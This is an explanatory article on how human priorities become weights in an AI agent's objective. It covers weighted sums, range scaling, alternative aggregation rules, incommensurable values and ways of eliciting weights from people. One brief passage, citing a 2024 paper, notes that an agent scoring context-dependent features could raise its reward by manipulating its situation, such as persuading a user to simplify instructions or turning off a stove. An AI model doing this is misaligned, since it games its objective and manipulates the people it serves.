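# How human priorities among factors are encoded as weights in an agent's objective

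## Factors, weights and objectives

In decision analysis and artificial intelligence, weights are numbers that record how much each of several considerations counts in an agent's choices. People rarely care equally about everything an action affects. A commuter who wants a short, safe trip may accept a much longer one for a small gain in safety. An agent acting for that commuter needs this priority in a form it can compute with. The usual method is to score every option on each consideration, multiply each score by that consideration's weight, and add up the results. Operations researchers, roboticists and developers of language models all use some version of this method. They get the weights either by asking people or by inferring them from what people choose and do.

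### The weighted sum

A *factor* is one separately scored thing that a person may care about in an outcome, such as speed or safety. Decision analysts also write of attributes, criteria or objectives, and roboticists of features. An option's *score* is the number it receives on one factor, and a *weight* is the number that multiplies that score. The *weight vector* lists the weights, one for each factor. With n factors, the total for an option x is

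U(x) = w1·s1(x) + w2·s2(x) + ... + wn·sn(x)

where s1(x) is the option's score on the first factor, w1 is the weight of that factor, and so on. This is a *weighted sum*. It can serve as an agent's *objective*, meaning the quantity that people build or train the agent to make as large as possible. A higher score always stands for a better outcome, so a natural measure that runs the other way, such as minutes of travel, has to be turned round first.

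Suppose a delivery agent must pick one of three routes, and its owner cares about speed, safety and quiet. Each route has a score from 0 to 1 on each of these factors.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Which route the agent takes depends on the weights. Here are the sums for three weight vectors, in the order speed, safety, quiet.

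| Weights | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1/3 each) | (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.50 | (0.3 + 1.0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60 | (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.67 | C |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.70 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.77 | 0.21 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.46 | 0.42 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.61 | A |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.20 + 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.37 | 0.06 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.81 | 0.12 + 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.56 | B |

Route C wins under equal weights because it does tolerably on everything, and it comes second under both of the lopsided vectors. Route A wins the second row despite a safety score of 0.2 because its speed makes up for the danger. The UK Government Analysis Function (2024), in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, calls such methods "compensatory" because a good result on one criterion can offset a poor one on another. An owner who finds 0.2 unacceptable at any speed needs to screen out such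 routes beforehand or use something other than a weighted sum.

All three routes are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other route beats them on one factor without being worse on another. If we add a route D with scores (0.5, 0.4, 0.8), route C beats it by 0.1 on every factor, so no set of positive weights will make the agent choose D. Weights therefore settle only the choice among Pareto-optimal options. *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977) describes a method that relies on this. An analyst proposes a set of weights, a computer finds the option with the highest weighted sum, and the decision maker decides in which direction, if any, to move from that option along the Pareto-optimal set. The decision maker can do this without fully specifying their preferences.

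### Where the form came from

The theory behind the weighted sum comes from decision analysis, which handles a hard decision by judging separately how likely and how desirable each consequence is. It measures desirability with a utility function, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the term. The function assigns a number to each consequence so that the option with the highest expected number is the one the person prefers. Multi-attribute utility theory extends this to consequences that differ in several ways at once. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory and its methods in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

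Asking a person about every combination of factor levels is impractical, since three factors with ten possible levels each already give a thousand combinations. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, described conditions under which the analyst can ask about one factor at a time. Two factors are *preferentially independent* of the rest if the trade-offs a person makes between them stay the same whatever the levels of the other factors. For the delivery agent, this means that its owner would give up as much safety for a faster trip on a loud route as on a quiet one. A factor is *utility-independent* of the rest if the person's preferences among gambles on that factor stay the same whatever the levels of the other factors. When there are three or more factors, if one is utility-independent of all the others and every pair that contains it is preferentially independent of the remainder,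 then the utility function must be either additive, like the weighted sum above, or multiplicative. For either form, the analyst needs the person to provide a utility function and a "scaling constant" for each factor. The scaling constants are the weights, and the additive form applies when they add up to 1.

Two coin tosses show the difference between the two forms. One toss leads to either a fast and safe trip or a slow and dangerous one. The other leads to either a fast and dangerous trip or a slow and safe one. The odds of a fast trip are the same in both tosses, as are the odds of a safe one, so a weighted sum gives both tosses the same expected total. An owner who much prefers the second toss, because it never gives a trip that is both slow and dangerous, does not have additive preferences, and a sum will misstate them. Keeney thought that the two simple forms were the practical ones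 once a problem had about four factors, and that they could be a good approximation even where their conditions did not hold exactly.

For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The two factors were shortage (blood that doctors requested but the hospital did not have) and outdating (blood that passed its legal lifetime of 21 days unused). A bigger order reduces shortage but increases outdating. Keeney checked the independence conditions with the nurse and arrived at a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

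Robotics uses the same form under different names. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to make the total large. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the reward for being in a state s was R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w is a list of their weights. The dot means multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could confidently write down the weights for driving well.

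A robot makes thousands of small decisions, so we evaluate its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Write μ(π) for the list of feature totals that a policy π can expect to build up over time, with later steps counting a little less than earlier ones. Since adding and averaging preserve weighted sums, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). A policy therefore has one score on each factor, as a delivery route does, and the weights that apply to a single moment of driving also apply to a whole way of driving.

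Somebody still has to write the features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used four for a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The speed feature was −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed. It is zero at the target speed of 1 and decreases as the car goes faster or slower than that. Formulas like this miss some of what people like or dislike about a drive, so the researchers added a fifth feature, a neural network that learned from *comparisons*, people's statements that one of two drives is better. A *reward model* takes that idea further. It predicts how good people would judge an output to be, and developers use its predictions as a training signal. Reward models are common in language model training, where qualities such as helpfulness have no obvious formula.

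Reward functions for self-driving cars are still typically weighted linear combinations, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two versions. One multiplies safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules by a weight each, and the other simply adds the four scores. Leaving out the weights is equivalent to setting them all to 1, so a unit of safety counts as much as a unit of progress. When designers do set the weights, they mostly do it by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked research teams how they had arrived at their driving rewards. All eight teams that described their process had started from a linear sum and then adjusted its weights or factors by trial and error until they were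 satisfied with how the car drove.

### What a weight means

Only the ratios between weights affect the agent's choices, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a choice. If the owner of the delivery agent replaces (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with (7, 2, 1), the totals become 7.7, 4.6 and 6.1 instead of 0.77, 0.46 and 0.61, and the agent still takes route A. Weights are usually made to add up to 1 for convenience.

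The ratio of two weights is a *trade-off rate*, the amount of one factor the person would give up for one unit of another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes it in reverse, as how much a person must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. If a route becomes faster but more dangerous, the weighted total stays the same when the gain in speed times the speed weight equals the loss in safety times the safety weight. The largest loss in safety worth accepting is therefore the gain in speed multiplied by the ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight.

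With weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight is 3.5, so a gain of 0.1 in speed offsets a loss of up to 0.35 in safety. With (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the ratio is about 0.29, and the same gain offsets a loss of only about 0.03. The weighted sum applies the same rate to every route, however dangerous it already is.

Trade-off rates are useful because people can check them more easily than raw weights. Most people have some view on how often a car may crash and still be worth using, but few have a view on whether a collision penalty of 50 is sensible. For example, an invented reward function gives 1 for completing a ten-kilometre trip, a total of −50 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked score equally when the car completes 50 trips for every crash, which is one collision every 505 kilometres. Any policy that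 crashes less often than that scores higher than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published reward functions and compared the results with rough estimates of how far human drivers travel between collisions. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, though one came from a racing video game, where road standards do not apply. One argument for lenient penalties is that a learning agent drives badly at first and may learn never to move if the penalty for crashing is too large. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start training with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The argument would then justify only the temporary weight, and the final weight would still need its own justification.

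### Why a weight belongs to a range

Factors come in units that can't be added together, such as dollars and lives in an example from Bell and colleagues. To combine them in one sum, a designer decides for each factor which outcome scores 0 and which scores 1. The distance between those two outcomes is the factor's *range*, and the weight is the value of moving from the worst outcome in that range to the best. Trade-off rates between scores therefore depend on the scale the designer chose.

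In this example, the delivery agent's weights are (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), and its speed score rises linearly from 0 at 40 minutes to 1 at 20 minutes. Routes A, B and C take 20, 34 and 28 minutes, which gives the speed scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.6 in the first table. Route A has the highest weighted total at 0.650, followed by C at 0.595 and B at 0.565.

Suppose the designer now makes the scale cover trips of up to 60 minutes but keeps the weights the same. A 20-minute trip still scores 1, but B's 34 minutes now score 26/40 = 0.65 and C's 28 minutes score 32/40 = 0.80.

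| Speed scale | Weights | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 20 minutes | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | 0.650 | 0.565 | 0.595 | A |
| 60 to 20 minutes | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | 0.650 | 0.758 | 0.705 | B |
| 60 to 20 minutes | (1.10, 0.35, 0.10) | 1.200 | 1.115 | 1.145 | A |

The agent switches to route B because the longer scale halves the weight given to each minute. The weight of 0.55 is spread over 20 minutes on the first scale, or 0.0275 a minute, and over 40 minutes on the second, or about 0.0138 a minute. Route A is 14 minutes faster than B, an advantage worth 0.385 on the first scale and 0.193 on the second. B's advantage in safety and quiet is worth 0.300 on both.

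Doubling the speed weight restores the old trade-off between speed and the other factors. Every total is then 0.55 higher than in the first row, which doesn't affect the choice, and A again beats B by 0.085. If the designer rescales the new weights to add up to 1, they become roughly (0.71, 0.23, 0.06). Someone who saw those weights next to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), without the scales, would wrongly conclude that two owners with identical priorities disagreed sharply about speed.

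The same correction applies to any linear scale. If the range changes from R to r, the weight should be multiplied by r/R, as Monat (2009) explains in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. A change of units also requires a correction. An engineer who changes a speed feature from metres per second to kilometres per hour makes every score 3.6 times larger, and must divide the weight by 3.6 to get the same behaviour. The driving rewards with no weights are therefore less neutral than they look, because choosing the units of each term also sets the trade-off rates.

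A factor's range can shift without anyone noticing. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes a *global* scale, whose ends the analyst fixes independently of the options, from a *local* scale, whose ends are the best and worst options on the list. On a local scale, adding a 60-minute route that nobody would take widens the range of the speed factor. If the weights stay fixed, this could change which of the other routes scores highest.

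Monat works through a case in which a local scale covers too narrow a range. A buyer compares three cars, an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900, and puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. A local scale from 0 to 10 gives the Cavalier 10 on price and the Accord 0, although their prices differ by only $200. The Cavalier wins with 7.0 against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord, even though the Accord is better on everything except price. When Monat corrects the weights for the narrow spread of prices, the weight on price drops to about 0.18 and the Accord wins easily. The correction is needed because the 0.7 expressed how much the buyer cares about car prices in general, while the local scale covered only a $200 difference.

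A factor can be a high priority and still get a low weight if the options barely differ on it. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family that rightly regards safety as highly important in a car. Under the guidance, if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a much lower weight than the other factors, because the difference between the safest and the least safe car hardly matters. People do not find this natural. Baron (2000) observes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that they easily say health is more important than money without paying much attention to how much of either is involved. Experiments have also repeatedly found that people adjust their weights too little when the range of a factor across the options changes.

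The owner of the delivery agent, for example, could sincerely say "safety matters most" and still want route A, if the riskiest route is only slightly riskier than the safest. They could equally want route B, if the riskiest route runs through a school playground. To get a weight from them, someone has to state the ranges of safety and trip time, then ask how much they value going from the riskiest route to the safest, compared with cutting the trip from 40 minutes to 20.

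## Encoding priorities that a fixed weighted sum cannot express

Stating the ranges gives a weight a definite meaning, but a weighted sum still applies the same trade-off rates to every option. Many people's rates vary between options.

### When a sum is the right form

When outcomes are certain, using a sum requires *mutual preferential independence*, which means that every group of factors, not only certain pairs, is preferentially independent of the rest. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (Engel and Wellman, 2014) cites a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu that a function of the form v1(a1) + v2(a2) + ... + vn(an) can reproduce a person's ranking if and only if this condition holds. The theorem needs at least three factors that matter to the person, and a ranking without sudden jumps. Each v scores how much the person values each level of one factor,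 and it can be a curve.

Engel and Wellman's example of a violation is a buyer of hard drives who cares more about access time when the drive is large, because slow access matters more with a lot of data. Suppose that, from the same starting price, this buyer would pay $40 extra for faster access on a large drive but only $5 extra on a small one. The trade-off between money and access time then depends on volume, so no separate scores for volume, access time and price will add up to the buyer's ranking. One remedy is to score volume and access time together as a single term. This requires more questions, because the person has to judge combinations of levels again. In Engel and Wellman's simulated auctions, allowing such joint terms led in most circumstances to significantly larger gains from trade than approximating the same preferences with a plain sum.

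When outcomes are uncertain, the sum needs a stronger condition, *additive independence*. It holds when a person's preference between two gambles depends only on the chances of each level of each factor, and not on which levels occur together. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) describes someone who breaks this condition by preferring good results to come together, the opposite of the delivery agent's owner in the coin-toss example. The person's utility is 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for healthy only, 1 for wealthy only and 0 for neither. Two gambles each give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth. The first makes all four outcomes equally likely, and its expected utility is 2. The second gives an even chance of both or neither, and its expected utility is 2.5, so the person prefers it.

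A weighted sum can represent the same person's ranking of guaranteed outcomes. With a weight of 2 on health and 1 on wealth, the totals are 3 for both, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither, which is the right order. Weights that rank every guaranteed outcome correctly can therefore still lead an agent to choose wrongly when its actions have uncertain results.

A multiplicative form also fits this person's gambles. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) writes it as 1 − kU = (1 − k·k1·u1)(1 − k·k2·u2)..., where k1 and k2 act as weights and k sets how the factors interact. Let h be 1 for healthy and 0 otherwise, and w be 1 for wealthy and 0 otherwise. With k = −1, k1 = 2 and k2 = 1, U = (1 + 2h)(1 + w) − 1, which is 5 for healthy and wealthy, 2 for healthy and poor, 1 for unhealthy and wealthy, and 0 for unhealthy and poor. Health therefore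 adds 2 to U when this person is poor and 4 when they are wealthy.

### A preference for balance

Even with two factors, fixed scores and no uncertainty, a weighted sum may be unable to rank a particular option first. For example, options X, Y and Z might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With non-negative weights a and b that are not both zero, X totals a, Y totals b and Z totals 0.4(a + b), which is 0.8 times the average of a and b. The larger weight is at least as large as the average, so X or Y always beats Z.

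A person may still choose Z, because having nothing at all of either factor is especially bad. Z is Pareto-optimal, so choosing it is not a mistake. A coin toss between X and Y would average 0.5 on each factor, but the person would still end up with nothing on one of them. More generally, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states that no linear weighting picks the options that lie in a dent in the Pareto-optimal set, and that this also limits which policies an agent can learn from a weighted sum.

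Other rules for combining scores can choose Z. In the table, the two factors are equally important except under the strict order and the threshold.

| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5·s1 + 0.5·s2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | X or Y |
| Strict order | s1 first, s2 only to break ties | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | X |
| Threshold | largest s1 with s2 ≥ 0.3 | fails | 0 | 0.4 | Z |
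| Weighted product | s1^0.5 × s2^0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Z |
| Smallest score | min(s1, s2) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Z |
| Chebyshev distance (smaller is better) | max(1 − s1, 1 − s2) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Z |
| Concave sum | 0.5·√s1 + 0.5·√s2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | Z |

"More important" means something different under each of these rules, and each has its own way of going wrong.

### Strict orders and thresholds

Economists call a strict order *lexicographic*, after the way a dictionary sorts words. No gain on a lower factor makes up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. If the owner of the delivery agent puts safety first, the agent takes route B, with safety 1.0 and speed 0.3. It would also take B over a route with safety 0.999 and speed 1.0. Finely measured scores hardly ever tie, so the lower factors almost never affect the choice.

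With a finite list of options, large weights can reproduce a strict order. The safety weight must be large enough for the smallest difference in safety to outweigh the largest difference in speed. Among routes A, B and C, the smallest gap in safety is 0.3 and the largest gap in speed is 0.7, so any safety weight more than 2.34 times the speed weight will rank them by safety. A new option can make that weight too small. If a route with safety 0.99 and speed 0.9 opens up, B is only 0.01 safer and 0.6 slower, so the safety weight must be more than 60 times the speed weight to keep B ahead.

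If safety and speed can take any value between 0 and 1, no weight on safety is large enough to ensure that safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. No real-valued utility function of any shape can reproduce that order. Suppose one did. At each level of safety, the fastest route would have a higher utility than the slowest, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. These intervals could not overlap, because the slowest route at a higher level of safety still beats the fastest at a lower one. Every interval contains a fraction, so there would be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

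A threshold is a less extreme way to put one factor first. The agent maximises s1(x) subject to s2(x) ≥ t, so the second factor takes priority until it reaches t and has no effect beyond that. With a safety threshold of 0.5, the delivery agent takes route C, which only just passes. With a threshold of 0.51, it takes B, which is six minutes slower. Somebody has to pick t in advance, and there may be no option that passes. A *thresholded lexicographic* rule handles that case by first maximising the smaller of s2 and t, then s1, so an agent that can't reach the threshold gets as close to it as it can.

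### Products, shortfalls and curves

A weighted product, s1^w1 × s2^w2 × ..., trades off percentage changes in scores. If safety has twice the weight of speed, a gain of about 2% in speed offsets a 1% loss of safety. Changing a factor's units multiplies every option's total by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice, whereas it can change the choice under a weighted sum if the weights stay the same. An option that scores zero on one factor gets a total of zero, even if that factor has a tiny weight. Adding a constant to a factor's scores can therefore reverse the choice, which never happens under a weighted sum. Suppose X scores 1 and 0 on two equally weighted factors, and Z scores 0.4 on both. Z wins because its product is 0.16 and X's is 0. If we add 1 to every score, X wins because its product is 2 × 1 = 2 and Z's is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96.

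An agent can also judge each option by its worst factor. It can maximise the smallest weighted score, min(w1·s1, w2·s2, ...), or minimise the weighted *Chebyshev distance*, max(w1(z1 − s1), w2(z2 − s2), ...), where each z is the best score available on that factor. A larger weight has opposite effects under these two rules. In the Chebyshev distance, it magnifies a factor's shortfall, so the agent gives that factor more priority. In the smallest weighted score, it makes the factor less likely to come out worst, so a designer who wants to protect safety has to give it a *smaller* weight.

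Chebyshev weights can also lead an agent to prefer a less balanced option. With weights of 0.7 on the first factor and 0.3 on the second, X is at a distance of 0.3 and Z at 0.42, so the agent chooses X. Both rules consider only the worst factor. An agent that maximises the smallest score is therefore indifferent between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.0), even though the second option is equal on one factor and better on the other. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary weighted sum breaks such ties.

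The last rule in the table applies a function f to each score before weighting and adding: w1·f(s1) + w2·f(s2) + .... The function is *concave*, meaning that each further gain adds less than the one before, so a factor counts for more when its score is low. With square roots and equal weights, a small gain counts five times as much for a factor at 0.04 as for one at 1.0. This rule is still a sum with one term per factor, so someone who chooses Z need not violate the independence conditions. The plain weighted sum can't express that choice because it uses the scores linearly. A concave sum still can't express the hard-drive buyer's preferences, and the designer has to choose f as well as the weights.

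### Tests of a concave rule

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) tested a concave function called split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). It turns a positive score x into ln(x + 1), and a score of zero or less into 1 − e^(−x). A score of 2 becomes 1.10, while −2 becomes −6.39. Offsetting a score of −2 on one factor would take a score of nearly 600 on another.

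The researchers compared SFELLA with an equal-weight sum and a thresholded lexicographic rule on four small grid-world tasks. Each task had one score for getting the job done and one for avoiding side effects. In the two bottle tasks, the agent carried bottles along a corridor and might drop them. In Doors, it could take a shortcut through doors it was supposed to close again, and in Sokoban, it had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. The researchers repeated each condition 100 times, each time with 5,000 learning episodes followed by 100 test episodes. They graded behaviour with a separate performance measure, hidden from the agents, that took off points for damage left at the end.

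| Task | Sum, learning | Threshold, learning | SFELLA, learning | Sum, test | Threshold, test | SFELLA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold agent during learning on three of the four tasks. The threshold agent sometimes stalled on the breakable bottles task because its early random moves led it into states where any way of finishing risked too much damage. The paper's abstract says that SFELLA reached the same optimal performance after learning, but in Sokoban it scored 4.36 against 40. Smith and his co-authors had also expected SFELLA to cope better than the threshold agent when they rescaled the scores,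 but they reported the contrary.

The plain sum did badly mainly because of its weights. When the researchers multiplied the side-effect score by 100, which is equivalent to multiplying its weight by 100, the sum scored 36.00, 43.62, 43.00 and 40.00 on the four tasks. These scores nearly match the threshold rule's, so a weighted sum was enough for these tasks.

Another of their tasks did reward balance. The agent could collect food at one end of a three-square corridor and water at the other, and its stock of each ran down while it collected the other. An agent using a linear sum settled on one resource, while agents using SFELLA or an older rule called MORE went back and forth. MORE uses the function −e^(−x), which levels off, so large gains add almost nothing. A variant of the task added a square with gold. When the gold was worth 1.6 a step, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last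 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent spent 40.

### Priorities that change with context

The importance of a factor can also depend on the situation. Vamplew and colleagues point out that brain regions that compute the value of options assign food a higher value when an animal is hungry. One way to encode this is to learn a new weight vector for every situation, but that takes a lot of data.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and lets context change the scores. For example, a kitchen robot should keep its distance from a hot stove but can pass freely over a cold one. Its owner values safety over efficiency in both cases, and only the relevance of distance changes. The objective in state s is θ1·φ′1(s) + θ2·φ′2(s) + ..., where the θs are the weights and each φ′ is a *calibrated feature*. A calibrated feature adjusts a raw score, such as distance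 from the stove, using the rest of the state, such as the stove's temperature. For a cold stove it should return the same score at every distance, so distance doesn't affect the choice even though its weight is unchanged.

The robot learns in two stages. First, a person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that they see no difference. A neural network adjusts that feature's scores until they predict the person's answers. Then the person says which of two states they prefer overall, and the robot fits the weights to these comparisons. The robot can reuse the calibrated features for another task or for a person with different weights.

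The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil around a table, with three features in each case. They compared calibrated features with a baseline network that learned one shared representation from the preferences of several simulated users. They measured accuracy by how often the learned objective picked the better of two test states. When context affected only one feature and each method had 100 preparatory questions, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 overall comparisons, and needed only a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy as the baseline. The lead was smaller when context affected all three features and each method had 300 preparatory questions. The simulated users' true objectives were themselves weighted sums of calibrated features, which favored the method.

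Twelve people then answered 100 questions on each of two features, distance from a person and distance from the stove. They rated every calibrated version as closer to their preferences than the raw feature, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Six of them broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six had five different views. This part of the study tested whether people can teach calibrated features and did not examine the weights. In the simulations, the networks sometimes failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off.

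*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a new risk that context-dependent scores create. An agent that adds up such scores over time has an incentive to get into contexts where high scores are easy to get, for example by persuading its user to give it simpler instructions. By the same logic, a kitchen robot could raise its total by turning off the stove.

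### Values with no common scale

All these methods assume that the person has a complete ranking to encode. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often don't, because some of their values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common scale. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If the two were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would make it the better option, but here it might not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

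No weights can represent such a gap, because one total is always higher than the other unless they are equal. The curves and products above also produce a single number, so they can't represent it either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable options. An agent that fills the gap with its own weights could, for example, steer people towards one career before they have formed a preference between careers.

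Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, puts the values on a common scale where possible, and then decides using a ranking that may leave some options uncompared. Weights belong to the second step, and there are none when the values can't be put on a common scale. For reinforcement learning, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend keeping a list of separate rewards when values or stakeholders conflict.

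Other researchers defend using a single reward. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising one reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for this position. It proves that a single reward can represent exactly those preferences that satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, plus a fifth about how preferences extend over time. Anyone who says that a goal doesn't fit a single reward must therefore reject at least one of these axioms, and can be asked to defend doing so.

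Preferential gaps violate the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Strict priority orders violate the continuity axiom, because someone who puts safety strictly before speed would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of a worse accident, however large the gain in speed. Few people behave this way in practice.

Constraints can break the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse a preference between them. Suppose the delivery agent's owner requires an expected safety of at least 0.5 and otherwise wants the highest expected speed. The owner prefers route B to route A, because A's safety is only 0.2. Now suppose a coin toss sends the agent down B on heads, and the owner chooses the route for tails. Choosing A gives an expected safety of 0.6, which meets the requirement,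 and raises the expected speed from 0.3 to 0.65, so the owner now prefers A. This reversal violates the axiom but is reasonable, and a company with an annual limit on emissions reasons in much the same way. Bowling and colleagues set out to identify the conditions under which a single reward can express a goal, and they don't claim that every goal meets them.

Defenders of completeness also use a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off. A person who can't rank staying against leaving might swap staying for leaving, and then swap leaving for staying with slightly less money. Neither trade goes against a preference, but together they leave the person with less money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's rule that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. A person following this rule would refuse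 the second trade. They conclude that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, although an agent that follows the rule has to remember what it gave up.

A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* gave a more practical defence, which does not depend on whether values are commensurable. The commenter wrote that an agent that calculates several scores and then combines them with a fixed formula is doing ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, but saw two advantages in keeping the scores separate. People can inspect them, and can change the formula while the agent is running.

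The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to measure their values on a common scale within a particular context, and that a utility function can represent their preferences there. The owner of a delivery agent can settle on weights for speed, safety and quiet even if they have no rate at which they would trade political freedom for income.

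## Asking people to state their weights

The simplest way to get the owner's weights for speed, safety and quiet is to ask for them. Decision analysts have several procedures for doing this, which often produce different weights for the same person.

### The main procedures

In a *direct importance rating*, the owner gives the least important factor 10 points and gives the others more points in proportion to their importance. Suppose quiet gets 10 points, speed 40 and safety 50. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.1 for quiet, 0.4 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and the agent takes route B. Ward Edwards's simple multi-attribute rating technique (SMART), from the 1970s, works this way. People find the question easy to answer, and developers sometimes put it to language models. But it leaves out how much each factor can vary, and Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix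 to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call it "an inadequately defined question".

In *swing weighting*, the owner compares the value of moving each factor across its full range. They imagine a route that is at the bottom of every scale, so it takes 40 minutes and is as dangerous and loud as any route the scales cover. They then choose the one factor they would most like to move to the top of its scale. This owner picks speed, because the move saves 20 minutes and even the riskiest route is fairly safe. Speed gets 100 points, and the owner gives 60 to the move from riskiest to safest and 20 to the move from loudest to quietest. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, and the agent takes route A.

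A *trade-off question* asks for a matching level instead of points. One route takes 40 minutes and is loud but as safe as possible. Another is equally loud but as dangerous as possible, and the owner shortens its time until the two routes seem equally good. If they stop at 28 minutes, which has a speed score of 0.6, the safety weight is 0.6 times the speed weight. If a quiet route of 40 minutes matches a loud one of 36 minutes, the quiet weight is 0.2 times the speed weight. Since the three weights must add up to 1, the speed weight is 1/1.8 = 0.56, the safety weight is 0.33, and the quiet weight is 0.11. These invented answers agree with the swing weights, but real ones often don't. The calculation is also only correct if the speed scores are, so an analyst who suspects they should follow a curve has to work out the curve as well.

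The *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks for the importance of each factor relative to each other factor, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The owner might say that safety is twice as important as speed, speed three times as important as quiet, and safety five times as important as quiet. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply a ratio of six. To reconcile them, the analyst can multiply each factor's three ratios, counting its ratio to itself as 1, and take the cube root:

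- Speed: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- Safety: (1 × 2 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.15
- Quiet: (1/3 × 1/5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.41

Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.31, 0.58 and 0.11. Saaty's own calculation uses the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which gives the same result for three factors. The repeated questions reveal inconsistencies that a single rating would hide, but ten factors require 45 questions. People are also usually asked about importance without being told the ranges, so the method has the same weakness as a direct rating.

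### Weights from a ranking alone

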